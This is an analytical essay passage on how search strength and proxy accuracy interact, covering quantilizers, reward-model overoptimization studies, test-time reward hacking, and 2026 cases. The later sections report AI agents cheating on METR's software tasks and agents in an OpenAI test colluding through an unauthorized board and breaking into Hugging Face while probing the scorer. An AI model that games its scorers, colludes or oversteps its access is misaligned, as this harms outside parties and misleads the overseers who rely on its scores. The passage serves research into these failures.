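A strong search is more likely than a weak one to reach options that people have never had to form a view about. Better proxies can't remove this reason to limit search, and anyone who blames the proxy has to accept it. The trouble still lies in the objective, though, because a search that went just as far among options people could judge would not have this problem.

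### Accuracy has to keep pace with strength

Under the information theorem, making an agent more capable can lower the requirement on its objective. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would have an attainability of 1, and the bound would be only 2.3 bits, because its designers would need to identify just one good outcome. The theorem therefore doesn't quite prove that a more powerful agent needs a better objective. The requirement rises when the agent selects harder among options that its designers haven't assessed.

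The quantilizer gives a simple measure of how fast the required accuracy rises. Suppose a share $f$ of the base distribution consists of harmful options that the proxy wrongly ranks above everything else. A quantilizer that samples from the top share $q$ returns one of them with probability $f/q$, as long as $f$ is no larger than $q$. To keep that probability at or below 1%, $f$ must be no more than $q/100$.

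| q | Selection strength | Largest tolerable share of overrated harmful options | Ordinary samples needed to check this |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-1}$ | 3.3 bits | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| $10^{-3}$ | 10 bits | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 20 bits | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| $10^{-12}$ | 40 bits | 1 in 100 trillion | 300 trillion |

The last column shows how many random samples would give 95% confidence that the share is small enough, provided no such option appears among them. Each extra bit of selection halves the tolerable share and doubles the number of samples needed.

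The size of the proxy's errors matters as well as their frequency. If the proxy is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ on any option the system can reach, the top-scoring option is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one, however hard the system searches. Steiner mentions the video game Breakout, where the score is a slightly wrong measure of good play. Bricks further back are worth more points, so a trained system tends to hit those first even if people would rather it finished the round quickly. The system still plays well when its skill far exceeds a human's, because the game contains no disastrous option that could score too highly.

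The strength view and the proxy view are therefore less independent than they appear. Someone who holds the proxy view and wants to allow 40 bits of selection has to explain why overrated harmful options are rarer than one in 100 trillion, or why the proxy's errors can't be large, while a defender of the strength view has to explain why no such assurance is possible.

A designer can also get that assurance by examining what the search returns before acting on it. If more than 1% of the options in the top fraction are harmful, 300 samples from that fraction have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whatever q is. This takes 300 checks instead of 300 trillion, but it works only if the people or programs doing the checking can recognize a harmful option that the proxy has ranked at the very top.

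## Experiments that vary selection strength and the accuracy of the score

The last two sections relied mostly on assumed errors, because nobody knows a real score's errors in advance. Experiments can strengthen the search or improve the score while holding the other fixed. Researchers then need a second measure to stand in for the true value, and what the results show depends on how closely that measure tracks it.

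### Strengthening the search against a fixed score

Tracking how human ratings change as a search gets stronger would take an enormous number of raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the true value. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy.

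The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold score for best-of-n and for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and each method has its own values. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For illustration, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the curve peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws, and the gain falls to zero at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million.

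Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 draws, then tested its predictions with 60,000. Picking the best of 60,000 draws amounts to about 10 nats, or 14 bits, of selection. That is a strong search for a laboratory experiment, but far short of the 40 bits in the argument against mild optimization.

The formulas are less certain than the rise and fall. The one for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score and found that this formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted those results about equally well.

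Independent normal errors can't produce a fall, as the theorems showed. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, the model learns to reward length. The search then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also found that, for the same improvement or damage, reinforcement learning moves the model much further from its starting point than best-of-n does, as measured by KL divergence. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the last one ended. KL divergence is therefore reasonable for comparing runs of the same method, but not runs of different methods. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the run earlier, though the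 paper notes that this result may depend on its training settings.

### Better scores and larger models

The coefficient $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher with larger proxies. In the illustration above, halving $\beta$ doubles the height of the peak and moves it from 147 draws to about 24 million. How much search is safe can therefore depend heavily on the quality of the score.

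More training data helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times didn't. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data size, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out.

Developers can also retrain the proxy on fresh labels as the language model changes. If they do this over $k$ equal stages, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts that the gold score will be higher by $\beta d\ln k$. At the distance where the gold score would peak with a single fixed proxy, four stages would multiply that score by about 2.4. This prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption.

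When language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters were optimized against the same proxy, the larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimization. Its gold score still peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Only two sizes were tested, so this is weak evidence that greater capability doesn't make exploitation of the proxy worse.

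Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) got a more worrying result in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, COVID restrictions, insulin doses and the video game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agents' networks by factors of 100 to 10,000, and in some settings also varied training length, the precision of the agents' actions or the quality of their observations. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents got less true reward, and in four of those five the drop was sudden.

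In one experiment, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded the agent for the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never arrived. Tests on the smaller networks would have given little warning of this behaviour.

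The kind of fault seemed to matter. Four of the rewards counted the right things but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these led to a drop in the true reward as the networks grew. The other five left something out, replaced it with something else or measured it in too small an area, and four led to a drop. This fits the earlier recommender example, where wrong weights did much less harm than omissions. But nine hand-written rewards are a small sample, and one of the apparently harmless ones lowered the true reward in Riverraid when the agent trained for longer.

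The two studies may disagree about larger models because their smaller models differed in whether they could exploit the proxy. Both of Gao's language models could probably write the kind of answer that the proxy overrated, while Pan's smallest networks may not have been able to learn the trick on the ramp. If so, greater capability is most dangerous when it makes a new exploit possible.

### How far apart the two rewards are

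*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) varied both the accuracy of the proxy and the optimization pressure in simple Markov decision processes. The study drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and mixed them in different proportions to get proxies of decreasing accuracy. As optimization pressure increased, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. In the rest, full optimization did at least as well as any gentler setting. These are toy problems, and the percentage depends on the mix of proxies, but the result counts against the idea that an imperfect proxy always fails under pressure.

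They explain the effect geometrically. They treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a solid with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in the same space. Training moves the point roughly in the proxy's direction until it reaches a side, then along that side in whatever direction still increases the proxy reward.

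Suppose a workshop has 200 planks. A chair takes two and a stool takes one. The owner wants only chairs, but the score counts both equally.

1. Starting from nothing, the system makes more of both at the same rate, until the wood runs out at about 67 chairs and 67 stools.
2. Giving up one chair then frees enough wood for two stools, which raises the score.
3. The system keeps making this trade until it has 200 stools and no chairs.

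If a stool counts for 0.4 of a chair instead, the wood runs out at about 83 chairs and 33 stools. Two stools now score less than one chair, so the system replaces its stools with chairs and ends with 100 chairs, the best result possible. The second score is still wrong, but no amount of optimization makes it harmful. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true one is 45° with the first score and 22° with the second, and optimization becomes harmful above about 27°.

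Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for stopping early. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and it stops optimization as soon as any true reward within that angle could start to fall. In the workshop, it stops when the wood runs out. Stopping there saves 67 chairs with the first score but loses 17 with the second.

An earlier version of the paper, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), reports that the rule prevented the drop in every experiment but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. This is one of the few measurements of how much reward is lost by optimizing mildly, and the loss is considerable given that most proxies in the main experiment did no harm when optimized at full strength.

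### Exact checks and imperfect ones

Researchers can isolate the effect of accuracy by generating one set of candidates and changing only how they choose among them. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, to generate up to 10,000 answers to each of 128 mathematics problems.

| Method of choosing | Problems solved with 100 draws | Problems solved with 10,000 draws |
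|---|---|---|
| Perfect recognition of right answers | 82.9% | 98.44% |
| Best result from majority vote or reward model | 40.50% | 41.41% |

With 10,000 draws, the candidates nearly always included a right answer, but the practical methods selected it less than half the time. Their success levelled off instead of falling, so this score failed less severely than Gao's proxies did.

Some tasks have an exact checker, which accepts an answer only if it meets the stated specification, as the checker for the formal proof language Lean does. Drawing more answers then leads directly to more solved problems. Brown and colleagues also report a large gain in programming, where unit tests (short programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones) select the answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56%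 with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

Unit tests are not exact, however. For 11.3% of the problems, the tests could give different results when run repeatedly on the same code. The same tests were also used to choose and grade the fixes, so a wrong fix that passed would have counted as a success.

Rejecting a correct answer is the less serious mistake. In a set of programming-contest problems, Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected some solutions known to be correct. A search can usually make up for this with more draws. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that it can't make up for the opposite mistake. Suppose each draw is correct with probability $a$, and wrong but accepted with probability $f$. If the system keeps drawing until the check accepts something, the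 result is correct with probability

$$\frac{a}{a+f},$$

no matter how many draws it can afford.

One study used two sets of simple programming tasks, choosing solutions with the standard tests and grading them with much more thorough hidden tests. Weaker models produced more wrong solutions that passed the standard tests. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

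They then included a penalty for accepting a wrong solution. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct solution, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. If the penalty is high enough, a weak model shouldn't attempt the task at all.

Extra draws can do harm because they mainly affect the hard tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with $a=0.5$ and $f=0.01$, and half are hard, with $a=0.01$ and $f=0.04$. A correct solution is worth 1, an accepted wrong one $-4$, and finding nothing 0.

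| Maximum draws | Average value with this check | Average value with an exact check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 10 | −0.15 | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | −1.05 | 1.00 |

Nearly all the easy tasks are finished after a few draws. Further draws mostly add accepted solutions to hard tasks, and four out of five of those solutions are wrong.

Like the theorems, these experiments couldn't have refuted the proxy view, because more draws can never lower the expected true value of best-of-n when the score is exact. They measure how quickly real scores become poor guides to true value as the search gets stronger, which varies greatly from one score to another.

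### A robot with perfect and faulty predictions

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) controlled both selection strength and the accuracy of the score in experiments with a simulated robot arm. At each decision, a control model proposed N short sequences of movements. A verifier predicted what each sequence would do, scored it with equal weight on progress and safety, and picked the one with the highest score. Because the robot was simulated, the verifier could make its predictions using either an exact copy of the robot's world or a copy with deliberate errors. The errors were either noise of about 10 centimetres in the positions of objects or an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly.

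They ran 60 cases ten times each. The row for faulty verifiers averages over the three kinds of error.

| Candidates and verifier | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, faulty verifier | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, searching with a faulty verifier still helped. It gave about half the gain in safe completions that a perfect verifier gave, but only a fifth of the reduction in violations.

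Some tasks went much worse. When the robot had to place a frying pan, increasing N from 5 to 75 with noisy positions raised the predicted score from 0.12 to 0.20, while the real score of the chosen movements stayed near zero. The robot almost never finished the task, although its completion rate reached 100% with the perfect verifier. In the hardest human-safety tasks, with an arm that responded too strongly, safe completions fell from 82% to 70% and violations rose from 10% to 18% as N rose from 30 to 75. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples because they show the effect clearly, and each task had only ten runs per setting.

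A stricter safety rule wouldn't have solved the problem. Even with a rule that allowed only movements the verifier predicted to be safe, the number of unsafe choices under position noise rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. Because the verifier had wrongly predicted that these movements were safe, no rule based on its predictions could have excluded them.

Even the perfect verifier wasn't a fully accurate objective. It predicted only five steps ahead, and progress could outweigh a predicted violation in its score. These flaws may account for some of the remaining violations.

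### Softer selection

If the top score is likely to be an overestimate, a system can keep its large pool of candidates but rely less on the top one. Soft best-of-n does this by drawing n options and choosing one at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the option's proxy score. With $\lambda$ near zero, the choice is close to a random draw from the base distribution. As $\lambda$ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

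Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analysed this method and best-of-n. They describe four ways true value can respond to stronger selection: it rises throughout, rises then falls, falls throughout, or falls then rises. They state a theorem that best-of-n allows no other pattern as long as true value is bounded and never negative.

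That is too general, because the expected true value from best-of-n can rise, fall and rise again as n grows. Suppose that options in the lower half by proxy score are worth 0 and the next 49% are worth 1. The top 1% are worth 0, except for the top 0.001% of all options, which are worth 1. The expected true value is then 0.49 with one draw, 0.90 with ten, 0.01 with a thousand and almost exactly 1 with a million.

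Their four patterns probably cover most practical cases, since few scores will behave so strangely. But in the exceptional case, anyone who planned to search until results got worse would stop soon after ten draws and never learn that a million would have been better. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best setting also requires some measurements of true value.

Khattar and colleagues compared soft and hard selection in the robot with N = 75, using a parameter $\beta$ that plays the same role as $\lambda$.

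| Verifier error | Setting | Safe completions, hard → soft | Violations, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | $\beta=16$ | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | $\beta=8$ | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Noisy positions | $\beta=2$ | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

Very soft selection ($\beta=0.5$) lost most of the benefit of having 75 candidates. The improvements are modest and may be partly luck, because each figure comes from 600 runs and the table shows a favourable choice from four settings. No single setting was best for every kind of error, so a designer who didn't know which kind the verifier had wouldn't know how soft to make the selection.

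### More cautious scores and safety filters

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, kept hard selection but changed the score. They trained a small network to predict the internal features that a reward model computes for typical answers. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. They subtracted this error from the reward model's score. The table gives the percentage of right answers at the best N and at N = 512, on two sets of mathematics problems and one of varied reasoning tasks.

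| Problems | Reward model | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the fall in performance on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer did best on two of the three sets, so on those problems adding the reward model's score to the penalty made the results worse.

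The penalty works somewhat like a quantilizer, since both favour ordinary answers. But in Yu and colleagues' method an unusual answer can still win if its score outweighs the penalty, so the method has no guarantee like the quantilizer's. It also has a disadvantage for anyone who wants transformative results, because the penalty would count against an excellent and original plan for being unfamiliar.

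Developers often put a safety filter in front of the reward model, so that the system returns the highest-scoring answer among those that pass. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows how this can fail even when the filter is very accurate on average. If 1% of draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, best-of-n returns an unsafe answer about 63% of the time with 100 draws and 99% of the time with 500. In the paper's experiments with language models, unsafe results rose with the number of draws because unsafe answers that had passed the filter became more likely to outrank every safe candidate.

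Wachi and colleagues propose limiting the average factor by which selection raises the probability of the answers it picks, which bounds the risk however many draws the system makes. This limit is weaker than the quantilizer's cap, as is a limit on KL divergence. If one in 1,000 answers that pass the filter is unsafe and the average factor is 10, their bound allows an unsafe result up to 9.6% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has the same average factor, but its bound is 1%. Neither method can remove unsafe answers that the filter has let through.

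### When the score is wrong about ordinary outputs

Mild optimization protects against scoring errors on rare outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an exact calculation for five possible outputs and two faulty scores, and it includes a scoring error on a common output.

| Output | Base probability | True value | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
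| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Score A overrates the two rarest outputs. Score B is nearly perfect except that it gives its highest mark to output a, which is worthless and makes up half of the base distribution. Wahi's formula for best-of-n gives these expected true values:

| Draws (n) | Score A | Score B |
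|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.000 |

With score A, the true value rises and then falls as the number of draws increases. With score B, even the second draw lowers the true value. A quantilizer with q = 0.5, which is only one bit of selection, returns output a every time and gets a true value of 0. Its guarantee allows this result because half of the base distribution is worthless.

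An error like this is easy to find. Anyone who looked at a handful of ordinary outputs would notice that the score gives 0.90 to something worthless that turns up half the time. Testing and mild optimization therefore complement each other, since testing catches common errors and limited selection makes rare ones unlikely to matter. Mild optimization alone isn't enough if nobody has checked the score on ordinary cases.

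Wahi also shows that moving further from the base distribution doesn't always increase the error. For example, three outputs might start out equally likely and all be worth 0, while the score gives the second one 1 and the others 0. If a system moves to probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, the score overestimates its true expected value by 0.15. If it moves only to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, the score overestimates it by 0.40, although the KL divergence from the base is about twenty times smaller. The error depends on whether the system moves towards the outputs that the score overrates.

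### What stood in for the true value

Gao's gold score comes from a language model in the same family of networks as the proxies. Gao and colleagues note that reward models may have a good deal in common, so the results might not carry over to human judgement. Their set-up also leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they want. A proxy that matched the gold model perfectly would have shown no decline in the gold score, even if both models favoured answers that people would regret choosing.

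Other studies had firmer standards. Brown and colleagues and Yu and colleagues could compare mathematical answers with known solutions, and Stroebl and colleagues could check code with much more thorough tests than the ones used to select it. But these standards exist because the tasks are narrow and the right answers are already known. No comparable standard exists for a plan to cure cancer, the sort of task that the argument against mild optimization is about.

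The harm in all of these experiments was a lower score for wrong answers, faulty code, a simulated car stuck on a ramp or a simulated arm touching something it shouldn't. None of the systems had an option that would do grave harm in the real world. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warn that their curves may not hold for models that can. A fall in accuracy from 79% to 72% is good evidence that a search has begun to favour errors, but it cannot be used to estimate how often a much stronger search would find a catastrophic option.

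## What strong search has done in practice, with exact and with faulty checks

In 2026, AI systems worked for hours or days on unsolved problems, and one large group of them broke into another company's computers. These cases lack the controls of the experiments in the previous section, but they involve much more capable systems and, in one case, real harm.

### Unsolved problems with an exact checker

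Mathematics offers the best examples of strong search with an exact checker, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI systems on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized, all still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked conjectures whose resolution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove it in Lean.

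A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, proving one for $247 and finding a counterexample to the other for $218. The other four models settled none. Further attempts, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, brought Astra's total to five. One of these results refuted a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per settled conjecture, and 172 completed attempts at 56 of the other conjectures produced nothing.

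Those failures cost money, but they didn't lead anyone to accept a false proof. In Stroebl and colleagues' formula, the share of accepted answers that are correct is $a/(a+f)$, where $f$ is the chance that an attempt is wrong but passes. If $f$ is zero, every accepted answer is correct.

On hard problems, $f$ has to be extremely small. If one attempt in a million is correct and one in a million is wrong but passes, half of the accepted answers are wrong. If only one in a billion is wrong but passes, 99.9% are correct. Epoch AI, which ran the test, acknowledges in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that Lean surely has bugs but expects false acceptances to be extremely rare.

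The strength of this search is hard to express in bits, because the number of bits depends on the base distribution. All six of Astra's attempts at one conjecture succeeded, so finding that answer takes almost no selection relative to Astra's own output. Relative to what mathematicians write, the same answer was so rare that nobody had produced it. Most of the selection presumably happened during Astra's training.

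### What a proof checker certifies

The checking program, Comparator, takes a trusted formal statement of the conjecture and the file the AI submits. It accepts the file only if the file proves exactly that statement, uses only Lean's three standard axioms and passes Lean's kernel, the core program that verifies proofs. Comparator's developers designed it to withstand cheating. For example, it rejects a file that redefines a term to make the conjecture trivially true.

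Comparator can't check whether a formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask, so the statement is itself a proxy for that question. Contributors to an open library had already written 50 of the 68 statements. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them, according to the test's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

An earlier project shows that resolving a formal statement does not always settle the problem it is meant to express. An AI agent tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine, from seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously settled. In one of the others, the word "density" had several possible meanings. The agent disproved the conjecture under one meaning and proved it under another, and a third version remains open.

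A wide search will tend to find statements that are easier to prove than their authors intended. If one statement in a hundred contains a slip that makes it easy to prove, and an agent can solve 2% of the rest, about a third of its accepted proofs will be of the flawed statements, even though every proof is valid.

A formal proof can also differ from the written one. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution, with a Lean proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has not checked the argument in the paper.

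### Manuscripts with and without formal proofs

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, so readers had to rely on the written argument for the rest.

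The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Lean would reject a proof that depended on such an error. The 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that includes only errors somebody had found, so the real rate could be much higher.

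Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he predicts in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. His concern is the results that have no Lean proof. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how its success rate varied with the kind of problem, or how often it produced a convincing but wrong proof.

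Two later results show how much time an exact checker can save. On 18 October, OpenAI's models produced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 claim about how waves concentrate, and the Lean version was ready the next day, according to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026). OpenAI also announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundations of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times reports that a committee of five physicists is withholding the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct.

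Mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the October texts as AI slop, and another mathematician couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem earlier in the year, the written proof took 18 pages and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A proof checker accepts any correct proof, readable or not, so even an exact checker is only a proxy for what mathematicians want. The harm here is mild, mostly wasted time and confusion.

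### Coding tests that reject right answers and accept wrong ones

Software tests are usually much less reliable than Lean. SWE-Bench Pro is a popular set of programming tasks from real software projects, in which a model must write code that passes hidden tests. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI audited the tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken.

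OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes several faults in coding tasks. Some tests required details that the instructions didn't mention, and some instructions left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. These faults mostly cause the tests to reject good work. Other tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. Software engineers found this last fault in 9.4% of the tasks and an AI-assisted review found it in 4.1%, which was the largest disagreement between the two reviews.

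The pass rate was a warning sign. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task and no broken ones scores 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes could come from tests that covered too little or from lucky guesses about unstated requirements, but others were probably copied answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

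As recently as February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for an older benchmark that had become contaminated, meaning that models had seen material from it in training. The audit shows that a widely trusted score can contain many errors, but it doesn't measure how much harm they caused. Measuring that would require knowing how the models' code performed in real use.

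### One set of runs, three scores

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

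| How METR scores detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

An invented example shows how the same runs can produce such different estimates. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the five cheating attempts are left out, and 80% if they count as successes. Twenty hours is therefore beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

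The estimate of over 270 hours uses the proxy, which is whatever the automatic scorer accepts. The estimate of 11.3 hours is much closer to the intent, which is to solve the tasks within the rules. Both come from the same model and runs. They differ by a factor of at least 24 only because of how METR scores the cheating, so the difference measures the gap between proxy and intent.

The 11.3-hour figure could understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if cheating had been impossible. Any cheating that METR missed would inflate the figure. Small changes on a few long tasks can also move the estimate a lot, and METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust.

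METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was so easy to see. If later models seem to misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A detector for cheating is another imperfect check, and a developer who trains a model until the detector finds nothing may get an honest model or one that hides its cheating better.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

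In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating many AI agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. An automatic scorer decided whether each agent had succeeded. During the test, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and had no part in the test.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation for METR that included six days at OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents quickly found a general way to cheat on the test, then tried for days to get the scorer to accept it.

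METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to understand how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The evidence about motive needs some caution, because noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined had false contents.

The proxy view explains this incident well. Agents might have been able to fool the scorer, which gave them a reason to study it, and the score did not count harm to outsiders. The second fault seems worse, because even a scorer that nobody could fool would have given full marks to an agent that broke into a company and then solved the assigned task properly. An objective that counted the harm to Hugging Face would have ranked the attack near the bottom.

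However, correcting the score for this one test might not have prevented the attack. A test score doesn't by itself make an agent try to pass. The agents presumably aimed for a high score because their training had rewarded high scores, and they would have done the same on a better test. If so, the faulty objective was the one they learned in training, as with the delivery robot that learned to look for green doors.

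A defender of the strength view can reply that much weaker agents, given the same scorer, could not have attacked anyone. Capable agents may seek information and access to other computers because these are useful for many goals. The agents also did the damage while they were still working, so a perfect scorer that later gave them all zero would have come too late to prevent it.

That harm came from running candidates, and it is the incident's best support for the strength view. But it also depended on the agents being able to reach Hugging Face. If they had been completely isolated, they could have spent just as long trying to cheat the same faulty scorer without harming anyone outside.

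### Closed tasks and open environments

A task is closed if the system can affect only its own submission and the designers care about little except whether that submission meets the specification. The Erdős test came close to this because neither the agents nor the checker had network access, and only the text of a proof left the agents' part of the system.

Even there, the spending limit failed, because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices and the test tracked spending using those of a cheaper model. Attempts that seemed to have reached $300 had actually cost between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the results afterwards, and the mistake did no harm beyond the extra cost. A similar mistake could have been much more expensive with an agent able to buy things or rent computers.

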